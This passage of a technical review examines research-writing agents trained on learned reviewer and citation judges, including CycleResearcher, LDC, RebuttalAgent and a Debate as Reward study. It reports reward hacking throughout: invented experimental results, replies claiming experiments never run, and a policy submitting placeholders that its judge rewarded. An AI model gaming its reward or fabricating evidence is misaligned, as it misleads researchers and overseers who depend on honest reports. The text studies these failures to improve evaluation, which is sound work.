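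Here x is the reference list, y_w is the paper with the higher score and y_l is the one with the lower score. The policy with weights θ gives a paper y the probability π_θ(y | x), and |y| is the paper's length in tokens. 𝔼 is the average over the preference pairs. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The developer chooses the values of the remaining symbols. β controls how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the two papers. The margin γ is the amount by which the better paper should lead, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

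A paper's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each additional token lowers the total. Dividing by |y|, the number of tokens, gives a per-token average that makes papers of different lengths comparable. The formula does not use the size of the gap between CycleReviewer's two scores.

Suppose CycleReviewer gives two drafts 5.8 and 4.9, and each draft has 18,000 tokens. Before the update, the average log-probability per token is −0.80 for the better draft and −0.78 for the worse one, so the policy is more likely to write the worse draft. With the invented settings β = 10 and γ = 1, the number inside σ is −8.0 + 7.8 − 1 = −1.2. The first term of the loss is −ln σ(−1.2), or about 1.46. With λ = 0.0001, the second term is 0.0001 × 18,000 × 0.80 = 1.44.

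The next table compares this starting point with two ways in which training could change the policy:

| State of the policy | Better draft, per token | Worse draft, per token | Preference term | Likelihood term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −0.80 | −0.78 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 2.90 |
| Better draft more probable, worse draft less | −0.70 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| Both drafts less probable | −1.20 | −1.60 | 0.05 | 2.16 | 2.21 |

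The preference term depends only on the gap between the drafts. It is lowest in the last row, where the policy has become much less likely to write either draft. The probability they lose goes to other text, which nobody has reviewed and which may be nonsense. The likelihood term counteracts this by penalising the policy when the better draft becomes less probable, so the middle row has the lowest total. Weng and colleagues added this term to stabilise training, and their results without it were poor.

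### No reference model, and a reviewer that stays fixed

Weng and colleagues chose SimPO over an iterative form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an older method that also trains on preference pairs. DPO compares each output's probability under the policy with its probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training. SimPO uses only the policy's probabilities, which saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. *SimPO* acknowledges that DPO can be just as efficient if the developer runs the reference model separately beforehand, but this is not standard practice.

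Another advantage of SimPO is that it directly trains the model to give the better output a higher average probability per token than the worse one. This matters because a language model writes by choosing probable tokens. With DPO, the better output can gain probability relative to the reference model and still be less probable than the worse one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that this is common.

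SimPO's drawback is that its loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that this gives the model more freedom to drift or collapse, and that the margin and length normalisation only partly fix the problem. Weng and colleagues restrain the policy in other ways. They use a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 80 times smaller than in the first stage, and go through each round's data only once.

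The likelihood term in CycleResearcher's loss helps prevent collapse but is a poor substitute for a reference model. A KL penalty would keep the policy close to the model that learned from human papers, whereas the likelihood term moves it towards the drafts that CycleReviewer scored highest. If CycleReviewer systematically overrates a certain kind of draft, both terms in the loss make that kind more probable.

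CycleReviewer does not change during this process. It was trained on human submissions to ICLR 2024, and the policy's first drafts resemble human papers because the policy has just learned to imitate them. Each later round can move the drafts further from the reviewer's training data. The reviewer also applies the same standards in every round, although Weng and colleagues suggest that the repeated rounds let CycleResearcher adapt to evolving publication standards.

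The CycleResearcher paper warns in its discussion of limitations that the policy could exploit loopholes in CycleReviewer's scoring without improving the research, because the two models are not updated together. For example, the policy might concentrate on superficial aspects of writing or repeat patterns that the reviewer rewards too highly. The planned remedy is to update the reviewer alongside the policy.

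That would help only if the reviewer learned which of the policy's papers it had overrated, and more training on the same human submissions would not teach it that. People would have to review some of the policy's papers, but the cost of human reviews was a main reason for using a reviewer model.

### Which parts of a paper the training reaches

Even a single preference pair is long, so Weng and colleagues shortened the text to fit into memory. In the second stage, the 12B model trains on at most 18,000 tokens and the two larger models on at most 10,000. The training code cuts off the end of longer texts. An average paper has 28,000 tokens, so the 12B model trains on at most 64 percent of it and the larger models on at most 36 percent. If the limit also covers the reference list and its abstracts, the models train on even less of the paper.

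The policy writes its motivation, introduction and method first, so truncation mostly removes the experiments, results and conclusions. But CycleReviewer scores the whole paper. Suppose two drafts have equally good introductions, but one loses a point for a careless results section. If truncation removes that section, training makes the other draft's introduction and method more probable, even though the difference in score came from the results.

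This also limits some forms of reward hacking. When a paper runs past the limit, the cut also removes its end marker, so the policy cannot learn directly from the preference pair to write longer papers. The larger models probably receive little direct training on how to present a results table. They can still learn to announce impressive results in the abstract and introduction, which remain after the cut.

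### Training on invented results

The most important design choice in CycleResearcher is that Weng and colleagues require the policy to fabricate its experimental results to speed up training. The policy writes the results section the same way it writes the introduction, by producing probable text, and CycleReviewer scores the finished paper as if the experiments had been run.

The reward therefore cannot depend on whether a method works. In ordinary research, an elegant idea may fail when someone tests it, and the researcher then has to change the idea or report a weaker result. CycleResearcher never has to, because training includes no experiments to test its ideas. A draft that reports an improvement of 3 points over the best existing method takes no more work to produce than one that reports 0.3 points. If CycleReviewer scores the larger claim higher, training will make CycleResearcher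 more likely to claim large improvements, even if its methods would not achieve them.

The reward still has some use, because a reviewer can recognise a better research question, a clearer method or a more sensible choice of baselines without knowing the results. Weng and colleagues say their main focus is developing ideas and writing papers, and they intend to have human researchers carry out CycleResearcher's plans in future work. But the score also covers the results, and the training cannot separate credit for a good plan from credit for invented evidence.

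For example, a sample paper by the 12B model proposes "World GPT", a model that predicts what will happen next in a video game so that an agent can learn with less practice. The paper reports an average score of 130.5 on 26 Atari games, compared with 126.7 for the best existing method. The results are presented as averages over three runs, but those runs never took place.

Some of the invention is visible in the text. The paper describes the scores as ranging from 0 to 100 but reports an average of 130.5. In a second table, which compares ways of training another system, DreamerV3, one row repeats all six numbers that the first table gave for a different system, EfficientZero. The text then describes the variant averaging 104.8 as slightly better than the one averaging 109.0.

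A careful reviewer could catch these mistakes by reading the manuscript, and a reviewer model that penalised them would reward the policy for avoiding them. The easiest way to avoid them would be to invent more consistent numbers, which would make the fabricated results harder to recognise.

Weng and colleagues also produced a demonstration paper with real experiments. Their slides list the steps as search, code generation, experiments and writing. The paper is about the gap between small networks' errors on examples they trained on (training loss) and on examples they did not (validation loss) as they learn tasks such as subtraction and division. These experiments need little compute. The demonstration shows that CycleResearcher can be part of a system that runs experiments, but it was separate from the training, which used fabricated results throughout.

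### Scores after training

After training, Weng and colleagues used CycleReviewer to compare CycleResearcher's papers with accepted conference papers from the Research-14k test set, 955 machine-learning and computer-vision preprints that appeared on arXiv in September 2024, and papers by the AI Scientist. The last group has only ten papers, all by an early version of the system that used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

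Overall scores run from 1 to 10 and the three sub-scores from 1 to 4:

| Papers | Overall | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 2.83 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 100% (real decisions) |
| Preprints | 5.24 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.57 | 29.63% |
| CycleResearcher-12B | 5.36 | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.60 | 35.13% |
| CycleResearcher-72B | 5.38 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.55 | 33.64% |
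| CycleResearcher-123B | 5.13 | 2.70 | 2.86 | 2.53 | 21.19% |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 2.48 | 2.69 | 2.15 | 0% |

Papers from the 12B and 72B models scored slightly above the preprints and well below the accepted papers. But these scores come from the model that supplied the training reward, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the research.

The soundness scores are a good reason to doubt CycleReviewer's ratings. Soundness should reflect whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. Papers from all three CycleResearcher models scored 2.70 or 2.71, about the same as the human preprints, although every result in the generated papers was invented. On average, CycleReviewer evidently did not detect that the evidence was missing.

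The AI Scientist, which does run experiments, received the lowest soundness score. Ten papers are too few for a precise comparison, and the AI Scientist's papers may well have had other serious faults. They cited 8.2 works on average, compared with 37.8 for CycleResearcher-12B. Weng and colleagues take the longer reference lists as a sign of better grounding in the literature, but CycleResearcher is given its references, while the AI Scientist has to find its own. The scores still illustrate the incentive to invent results, since this reviewer rated a system that did so above one that ran real experiments.

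The largest model, the 123B, scored lowest of the three. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because the 12B model trained on longer texts in both stages. The 72B model had the same length limits as the 123B model but scored 0.25 points higher, so the starting model may also matter. CycleReviewer and the 123B policy both started from Mistral-Large-2, but there is no sign in the policy's scores that the reviewer strongly favoured text from its own base model.

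The paper gives two acceptance rates for the 12B model, 35.13 percent in its results and 31.07 percent in its introduction. CycleReviewer accepted 29.63 percent of the preprints, so CycleResearcher's lead over them is either 5.5 or 1.4 percentage points, depending on which rate is correct.

### How much the preference stage adds

Weng and colleagues also trained versions of the 12B model with parts of the procedure removed:

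| Version of the 12B model | Average score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 5.12 | 29.80% |
| Preference training without repeated rounds | 5.21 | 32.91% |
| Full training | 5.36 | 35.14% |
| Full training without the likelihood term | 4.91 | 12.03% |

Without the likelihood term, the model produced repetitive text and serious errors, and it scored lower than the model with no preference training. This fits the worked example, in which the preference term alone favoured making both drafts less probable. The lower score also shows that CycleReviewer can detect some of the policy's failures, but repetition is an obvious fault, and the reviewer might still miss subtler ones.

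Repeated rounds of preference training seem to matter more than the first. One round raised the score by 0.09 points, and repeating it raised the score by another 0.15. Fresh drafts may have given the policy more useful comparisons, or the policy may have gradually learned what CycleReviewer overrates. CycleReviewer's scores would rise in either case, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

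In total, the preference stage added 0.24 points. That is about half of the 0.45-point gap between preprints and accepted papers, but much less than the 1.05-point gap between CycleResearcher-12B and the AI Scientist. Without preference training, the 12B model still scored 0.81 points higher than the AI Scientist. Most of its advantage therefore comes from imitating accepted papers and from differences in the underlying models and in how the two systems work, rather than from reinforcement learning.

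After imitation alone, the 12B CycleResearcher model scored 0.12 points below human preprints. After the second stage, preference training, it scored 0.12 points above them, but that stage trained it on scores from CycleReviewer, the same model that scored the papers for this comparison.

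## Other research agents trained on learned judges

After CycleResearcher, other developers applied the same approach to shorter texts. LDC, Scientific Thinker and an idea generator from TCS Research write research ideas, while RebuttalAgent and InternAdvocate write authors' replies to reviewers. None of the five writes a full paper, so their results do not show whether training on a learned judge improves papers.

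Short outputs make training easier. CycleResearcher's preference stage had to cut off much of each paper, but the TCS generator's ideas are at most 256 tokens long, so the policy can learn from everything the judge scored. An idea also doesn't need a results section, which removes the most obvious reason to fabricate results.

### Rewards from peer reviews

In *LDC*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reads a research paper and proposes a follow-up study, with a method and an experiment plan. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 ideas that Llama 3 had extracted from ICLR papers. They then used reinforcement learning with three reward models, which score novelty, feasibility (whether a team with limited computing could do the work in a month or two) and effectiveness (how likely the experiments are to succeed).

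Li and colleagues trained the reward models on 3,271 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They used the novelty scores in the 2023 reviews directly. For novelty in 2024, and for feasibility and effectiveness in both years, they prompted Llama 3 to infer a score from the paper and its reviews.

The effectiveness labels depend mainly on a paper's experimental results, but the reward model receives only the idea, so it has to predict whether the plan will work. The feasibility labels have a different weakness. Every idea comes from a finished paper, so somebody had already carried it out. A reward model can learn from such data which ideas take a lot of resources, but the data include few impossible ideas, and a policy can easily write one.

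Li and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm older than GRPO. In PPO, a second model estimates the expected reward, and the policy learns to repeat choices that earn more than the estimate. They trained on each reward separately because a combined reward would stay the same if feasibility rose and novelty fell by the same amount.

Each run produces a controller, a matrix W that shifts the model's internal activations M towards one of the three qualities. The controllers are combined when the model writes:

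$$M' = M + \varepsilon_n W_n M + \varepsilon_f W_f M + \varepsilon_e W_e M$$

The weights ε set the strength of the novelty, feasibility and effectiveness controllers, and a weight of zero switches a controller off. The simplest version keeps all three at 1. Under dynamic control, a small recurrent network sets new weights for each sentence based on the sentences before it, so the model can emphasise novelty while describing the method and feasibility while planning the experiments.

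To train this network, Li and colleagues collected 1,000 of the model's ideas with overall scores above 8. They used the reward models to score each sentence, then rescaled those scores to weights between 0 and 5. If scores range from 0.2 to 1.0, for example, a sentence with 0.8 for novelty and 0.4 for feasibility gets weights of 3.75 and 1.25. The network learns to reproduce the pattern of emphasis in ideas that score well. Its training targets may be rough, since the reward models learned to score whole ideas rather than single sentences.

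With GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama 3 version scored 5.7 overall without controllers, 6.1 with fixed weights and 6.3 with dynamic control. Fifteen human experts graded ideas based on 30 papers. They gave the Llama 2 version 4.4 after fine-tuning alone, 5.3 after reinforcement learning and 5.6 with dynamic control.

The experts supplied none of the reward, so their scores are good evidence that training on learned judges can produce ideas that people rate more highly. But the experts spent only about three minutes on each evaluation, which is long enough to judge whether a plan looks promising, and nobody tested whether the plans worked.

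Separate scores also show a trade-off that a single average would hide. When Li and colleagues raised the novelty controller's weight from 1 to 4, novelty rose from 6.4 to 7.3 and feasibility fell from 6.1 to 4.9.

They also compared the reward models with experts on 90 generated ideas, including some from the trained policies. The correlations ranged from 0.74 for novelty to 0.83 for feasibility. This test is more relevant than accuracy on human papers, but the ideas came from three versions of the system that differed in quality, which probably raised the correlations. During training, the judge has to tell apart ideas from the same version.

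### Rewards from citations

Citations reflect some of a paper's later use, which reviewers can't observe when they score it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers from the same field and period has more citations. It reads both titles and abstracts and reasons about them before choosing. They trained it with GRPO on 720,341 pairs, giving a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The version they then used as a reward model has 4 billion parameters and chooses correctly for 77 percent of test pairs.

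The policy, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It produces a group of G ideas, and Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other. Each idea's reward is its win rate:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{number of ideas it beats}}{G-1}$$

In a group of four, an idea that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 0.67. GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards, with a KL penalty.

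Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group stays at one half throughout training, whether the policy is producing better ideas, producing worse ones or learning to exploit the judge. To measure progress, a developer has to compare the policy's ideas with those of an earlier model.

Tong and colleagues had three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compare the trained policies with their starting models and decide by majority vote. The trained policy with 30 billion parameters beat its starting model on 81.5 percent of 200 test papers, and the one with 4 billion won on 76.5 percent. The win rates were similar, at 83.0 and 76.0 percent, when the ideas built on papers published after the training period.

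Most of this gain did not depend on learning from citations. Tong and colleagues also trained the larger policy with the ordinary Qwen model from which they had built Scientific Judge. That policy beat the starting model 73.0 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change, so training with the ordinary judge produced 23 of the 31.5 percentage points of improvement. Learning from citations added the other 8.5 points, or 12.5 on the later papers. The 23 points may come from features that language models generally rate highly, and all three evaluators were language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas experimentally.

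*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), the paper behind the TCS generator, criticizes how Scientific Judge was trained. The papers in each training pair usually have different research goals, so the judge may reward popular topics. It also reads abstracts, so it may reward the way authors phrase their results. The labels also record only which paper won, not by how much.

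They instead split each paper into a research goal and an idea for achieving it, leaving out the results. They sorted about 100,000 computer-science papers from 2010 to 2024 into five classes by citations per year, from under about 0.3 to 40 or more. They trained the reward model on half the papers and the policy on the other half, so that the policy could not gain reward from ideas the reward model had memorised. The reward model predicts the exact class 48 percent of the time, and the predicted class sets the reward, from 0 to 5.

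The policy first learned to reproduce the papers' ideas from their goals. It then trained with a variant of GRPO, writing four ideas for each goal under a KL penalty. Because only five rewards are possible, all four ideas will sometimes get the same reward, and the policy then learns nothing from that group.

Giving every idea in a group the same goal prevents the policy from gaining reward by switching to a fashionable topic. This only partly answers the objection to Scientific Judge, because each paper supplies one goal and one idea. The new reward model was never trained on a more cited and a less cited idea for the same goal, yet it has to make this comparison when the policy is trained. Some of its accuracy may come from recognising popular goals, which doesn't help it choose between four ideas that share a goal.

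Kale and colleagues tested the policy on 7,472 goals. Three OpenAI models compared each generated idea with the idea from the real paper and classified the generated one as impactful or not. The majority vote was "impactful" for 30.7 percent of the starting model's ideas, 26.6 percent after fine-tuning, and 51.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

The evaluators' pass rates differed widely. GPT-5.1 passed 19.9 percent of the final policy's ideas and GPT-4.1 passed 81.8 percent. All three evaluators ranked the final policy first, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. But all three are language models, and they may prefer the same kind of text as the reward model.

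Kale and colleagues describe the trained policy's ideas as more concrete and easier to implement. One example, an idea for face anti-spoofing (detecting photographs or masks used to fool a face-recognition system), includes several new network components and a two-stage training plan. It also includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built the method. The version without reinforcement learning produced a vaguer claim of improvement for the same goal. Removing results sections from the training data evidently did not keep such claims out of the models' output.

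### Replies to reviewers

In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) trained RebuttalAgent to answer one reviewer comment at a time. Given the review and relevant excerpts from the paper, it describes the reviewer's likely attitude and main concern, plans a strategy, and then writes the reply. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on about 70,000 examples that GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and other models had written using the paper authors' real replies as a guide.

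They then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO, using a copy of it as the judge for most of the reward. The copy scores the reasoning, the quality of the reply and how much the reply differs from a stock template. Each score makes up 30 percent of the reward, and the remaining 10 percent comes from a format check. Without the template score, the policy wrote repetitive numbered lists of supposed revisions, which He and colleagues regard as reward hacking.

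They built a separate evaluator called Rebuttal-RM from more than 100,000 replies. Their team scored authors' replies that had led a reviewer to raise the paper's rating, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the machine-written ones. Rebuttal-RM was mainly a held-out judge, but in one experiment He and colleagues used it as the reward. They compared the resulting policies on a ten-point scale, with three experienced reviewers rating replies to 100 comments:

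- The starting model scored 7.96 from Rebuttal-RM and 8.50 from people.
- The policy trained on its own judgments scored 9.42 and 9.57.
- The policy trained on Rebuttal-RM scored 9.45 and 8.96.

Rebuttal-RM rated the two trained policies almost equally, but in human ratings, the policy trained on Rebuttal-RM improved on the starting model by less than half as much as the other did. The reward was still useful, but Rebuttal-RM's score greatly overstated how much that policy's replies had improved. Choosing a different judge can also change the ranking of systems. People and Rebuttal-RM both preferred the main RebuttalAgent to OpenAI's o3, but GPT-5 gave o3 8.64 and RebuttalAgent 7.83.

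InternAdvocate answers a whole review and can search arXiv for supporting papers. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* describes a reward based mainly on the similarity between the agent's reply and the real authors' reply, as measured by an existing model called POLAR-7B. No simulated reviewer reacts to the agent's reply. Fixed rules add or subtract reward for format, number of searches and citations, including a penalty if the reply cites any paper the search did not return. The training algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), resembles GRPO but adjusts the probability of each output as a whole instead of token by token.

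Human annotators preferred InternAdvocate's reply to the real authors' reply in 80 percent of comparisons, against 70 percent for the model before training. Every reported percentage is a multiple of five, which suggests there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per system, in which case the improvement would be two comparisons.

The same project trained InternReviewer, which writes reviews, with a similar reward. Annotators preferred its reviews to human ones 85 percent of the time, up from 80 percent before training. The project suggests using InternReviewer to assess machine-written manuscripts. However, InternReviewer gives no numerical score, so it could not directly replace CycleReviewer as a reward.

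A good reply may clear up a misunderstanding or report a real correction to the paper. A reply can also persuade the reviewer without doing either, and neither system's reward distinguishes these cases. One of RebuttalAgent's sample replies answers a reviewer who asked whether a particular design choice affected performance. It says the authors ran additional experiments and found that one option converges slightly faster, but the model had run no experiments. To prevent this kind of fabrication, He and colleagues had removed comments that ask for new experiments from the training data, yet they present the reply as an example of rigour.

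Rebuttal-RM's scoring guide gives credit for committing to revisions and taking specific actions, so a reply can earn credit by describing a revision that nobody makes. InternAdvocate's instructions forbid invented experiments, but they also call for a description of any changes made to the manuscript, which the model cannot edit. Its reward checks citations against the search record but has no similar check on claimed experiments or revisions. When the real authors ran new experiments, the similarity score may even be higher for a reply that falsely reports new experiments.

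Changes in reviewers' ratings would at least show whether a reply was persuasive, but the InternAdvocate project left ratings out because only those from after the discussion were available. A reviewer may raise a rating because the paper improved or because the reply sounded convincing, so ratings would not separate the two either. A judge would need to compare the paper before and after revision and check whether the promised changes fix the fault.

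### What each reward leaves out

Only CycleResearcher, included here for comparison, writes full papers:

| System | Writes | Reward based on | Algorithm | Reported change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher (12B) | Full paper with invented results | ICLR reviews | SimPO | 5.12 to 5.36, from its own reward model |
| LDC (Llama 2) | Method and experiment plan | Review scores and labels inferred by Llama 3 | PPO | 4.4 to 5.6, from human experts |
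| Scientific Thinker (30B) | Title and abstract | Citation comparisons | GRPO | Beats starting model 81.5% of the time, by language-model vote |
| TCS idea generator | Short idea for a given goal | Citations per year | GRPO variant | 30.7% to 51.7% judged impactful, by language-model vote |
| RebuttalAgent | Reply to one comment | Its own judgments | GRPO | 8.50 to 9.57, from human reviewers |
| InternAdvocate | Reply to one review | Similarity to real replies, plus rules | GSPO | Preferred to authors' replies 80% of the time, up from 70% |

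Review scores reflect both the quality of an idea and how well the researchers carried it out and described it. When a developer uses such a score to label the idea alone, a promising idea with careless experiments gets a low label. The score also doesn't measure whether other researchers could reproduce the results or build on them, since reviewers give it before anyone has tried.

Citations capture some of a paper's later use, but they can't show whether the paper is correct. They depend on its field, visibility and age, and important work may take years to attract attention. To test whether their judge was simply recognising prestigious authors, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member. Training still improved the judge's accuracy, so prestige doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, the judge could have learned which topics and styles attract citations,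 and a policy can copy those without producing better ideas.

Simulated reactions to a rebuttal cover even less, because the judge scores the reply and not the revised paper. If RebuttalAgent promises a missing experiment, it gets the same reward whether or not the authors run it.

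## What agents learn to write for a higher score

Training can raise a judge's score for three reasons. The policy may have learned to do better research. It may have learned to produce features that usually accompany good research, such as ablation tables, while the research stays the same. Or it may have learned to exploit flaws particular to its judge, with changes that would not impress anyone else. All three can happen in one training run, and the judge's score alone can't distinguish them.

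### Telling the explanations apart

Other observations can separate them:

| What the policy learned | Score from its own judge | Score from an unrelated judge | What happens when someone runs the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better research | Rises | Rises | Claims hold up more often |
| Features that usually accompany good research | Rises | Usually rises | No improvement |
| Flaws particular to its judge | Rises | Little or no change | No improvement |

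An unrelated judge helps detect flaws specific to one judge, but it is much less useful for telling the first two rows apart. If long papers with many tables are usually better, most judges, including people who read quickly, will have learned to score them higher.

Running the study is the most direct test, but it takes the most resources. A developer could more easily have a third model rewrite drafts from before and after training in one common style, leaving the research unchanged, and then score them again. If the difference in scores disappears, it came from the wording, but if it remains, the policy may have improved the research or added content that survives a rewrite, such as extra tables.

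Higher scores often reflect a mix of better writing and changes that appeal only to the reviewer model. For example, training on Rebuttal-RM raised human ratings of the rebuttal policy's replies, but by much less than it raised the scores Rebuttal-RM gave them.

### A reward for submitting no idea

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how a policy exploited its judge. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to propose a method for a given research question. Each question came from a paper accepted at ICLR 2024 or NeurIPS 2025. The judge compared the proposal with that paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched and 0 if it didn't.

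This judge was a prompted model, GPT-OSS-120B, rather than a reviewer model fitted to peer reviews. Salimi and colleagues used review scores only to choose the data, keeping roughly the top-scoring half of the accepted papers. They chose matching because language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. Matching should also make polish less useful, because an idea is rewarded only if it agrees with a particular paper. However, an idea better than the published one gets no reward, and they acknowledge that the reward may favour proposals that resemble existing work.

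The policy still learned to earn reward without good ideas. Salimi and colleagues read its outputs during training and found that some ideas had become excessively long. Others were very specific but irrelevant to the question, or vague and generic. A vague idea can pass because nothing in it contradicts the abstract.

In one run, the policy learned to submit a placeholder, such as "... your answer here ...", instead of an idea. The judge had the research question and the real abstract in its prompt, and while reasoning about the placeholder, it filled in the missing idea itself. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a strong match and gave a reward of 1.

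The average reward in that run stayed near zero for six epochs, rose sharply, and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. Salimi and colleagues discovered the problem by reading samples that had earned a reward of 1. The reward alone would have suggested that the policy struggled at first and then mastered the task.

The training algorithm helps explain the sudden rise. Salimi and colleagues sampled eight ideas per question and used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all eight ideas earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. If seven earn 0 and the eighth is a placeholder that earns 1, the mean is 0.125, so the placeholder gets an advantage of 0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. Placeholders then become more common, so more groups of eight contain one, and the process speeds up.

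The policy's published instructions show the required format with bracketed descriptions of what to write in each part, and the policy may have produced its first placeholder by copying that format. *Debate as Reward* describes the policy as writing placeholders intentionally, but it could produce them without intending to.

This exploit clearly belongs in the last row of the table, since neither a person nor a judge without an abstract to copy from would have given the placeholder any credit. The longer and more detailed ideas are harder to classify, because many other judges might have rewarded them too.

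### Redesigning the judge

Salimi and colleagues responded by rebuilding the judge. They tried more than 50 prompting strategies and tested each change on a fixed set of 177 cases. Each case contained a research question, an abstract and an idea generated in one of their training runs. Some of the ideas were known reward hacks. Seven experts decided by majority vote whether each idea matched its abstract.

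They cared most about precision, the share of rewarded ideas that the experts also counted as matches. Recall is the share of the experts' matches that the judge rewarded. The main designs compared as follows, averaged over five runs:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| One prompted call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Staged novelty review | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
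| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

A version with one analyst reached a precision of 0.906. In the final design, two analysts break the abstract and the idea into their main technical components and discuss whether they match. An evaluator then reads the discussion and gives the reward. All three are copies of GPT-OSS-120B with different instructions, and the analysts' instructions include not supplying an idea when they receive a placeholder.

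The final judge is less accurate overall than the single call, because it rejects 70 percent of the ideas that the experts accepted. Salimi and colleagues consider this a good trade because rejecting a valid idea mostly slows learning, while rewarding an invalid one can teach the policy a shortcut. The placeholder run supports their argument, since a single kind of false reward was enough to dominate training.

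The improvement came from the combination of roles and carefully revised prompts, rather than from discussion between agents alone. An earlier committee had a moderator, an analyst, a critic and an evaluator. Removing the analyst lowered precision to 0.78, while removing the evaluator made the committee reject nearly everything, which lowered recall to 0.03. Loosely written roles also led to inconsistent judgments and new exploits.

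### What perfect precision shows

The final judge's precision of 1.00 rests on few cases. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the experts counted about 56 of the 177 ideas as matches. With a recall of 0.30, the judge accepted about 17 of them. Even if 17 independent acceptances are all correct, the true precision could be as low as about 84 percent (the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). Five runs on the same cases add little evidence, because a judge tends to repeat its decisions.

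Salimi and colleagues also chose the judge using the same 177 cases on which they report its precision. A judge with a true precision of 93 percent would have about a 29 percent chance of making no errors in 17 acceptances. With dozens of designs tested, one could easily reach 1.00 partly by luck. Results for larger committees suggest some luck was involved, since precision was 1.00 with two, four or six analysts but 0.962 with three, and there is no obvious reason for an odd number to do worse.

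A larger test set would fix both problems, but the policy would still keep changing during training. Salimi and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so the policy could move far from its starting model. Their training data contained 2,476 questions. If each of the 15 epochs covered all of them, with eight ideas per question, the judge scored about 297,000 ideas. A flaw in the judge that one output in 10,000 triggers would probably not show up in a test set of 177 cases, but it would show up about 30 times in training even if the policy never changed. Each time, training would make that kind of output more likely.

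The fixed set therefore shows that the final judge resists the kinds of hack its designers had already found, but it does not test the judge on hacks the policy has yet to discover. A better test would be to have experts label a fresh sample of the ideas that the final judge rewarded late in training.

### How experts rated the ideas

The closest that Salimi and colleagues come to such a test is an expert evaluation of the finished policy. PhD candidates supplied 30 open research questions from their own fields of computer science, and AI experts rated anonymised ideas from each system on a scale from 1 to 5:

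| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Fine-tuned on paper abstracts | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| LDC | 2.62 | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| Trained policy, best of 10 | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

The experts' ratings for novelty and effectiveness are good evidence that the policy learned more than how to exploit its judge, because these questions had no published answer to match and the experts had supplied none of the reward. The abstract of *Debate as Reward* also lists feasibility among the improvements, but the experts rated the trained policy slightly below its starting model on that measure.

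The comparison also favored the policy, which wrote ten ideas for each question and picked the one it considered most novel, while the starting model wrote only one. Automatic ratings on the ICLR questions suggest that training accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain in novelty, and picking from ten ideas for the rest. A separate Qwen model gave the starting model 3.77 for novelty, the trained policy 4.14 for a single idea, and 4.28 for its pick of ten.

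It is harder to say whether the experts were responding to better research or to features that usually accompany it. One question was how to detect hallucinations in large models without access to the truth. The starting model's answer was to pay crowdworkers to rate the outputs. The trained policy's answer was to ask the large model follow-up questions and check its replies for contradictions. Two of the other systems, GPT Researcher and the second version of the AI Scientist, also suggested consistency checks, so the basic idea was not unusual. The policy's answer was more than twice as long as the starting model's and described the procedure step by step.

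That extra detail could mean the plan is better, or just that an ordinary plan is described more fully. Length alone is not the explanation, because the policy's answer was shorter than the starting model's in one of the three published examples. Testing the plans would make this clearer, but the experts only read them.

### Wording that reviewers reward

A more direct way to study the second explanation is to change how a paper is written while keeping its research the same. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. They removed the authors' names and affiliations, and used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to produce 4,080 rewritten versions.

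Most rewrites changed one of six aspects of the writing, in either a positive or a negative direction. For example, a positive rewrite for novelty stated the paper's supported claims more assertively, and a negative one stated them more cautiously. The rewriting models could revise text, captions and tables, but were instructed to keep the methods, reported values and findings.

Five AI reviewers scored the originals and the rewrites: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each used a standard prompt and a strict one. The average changes in overall score, relative to the original paper, were:

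| Aspect of the writing | Positive rewrite | Negative rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
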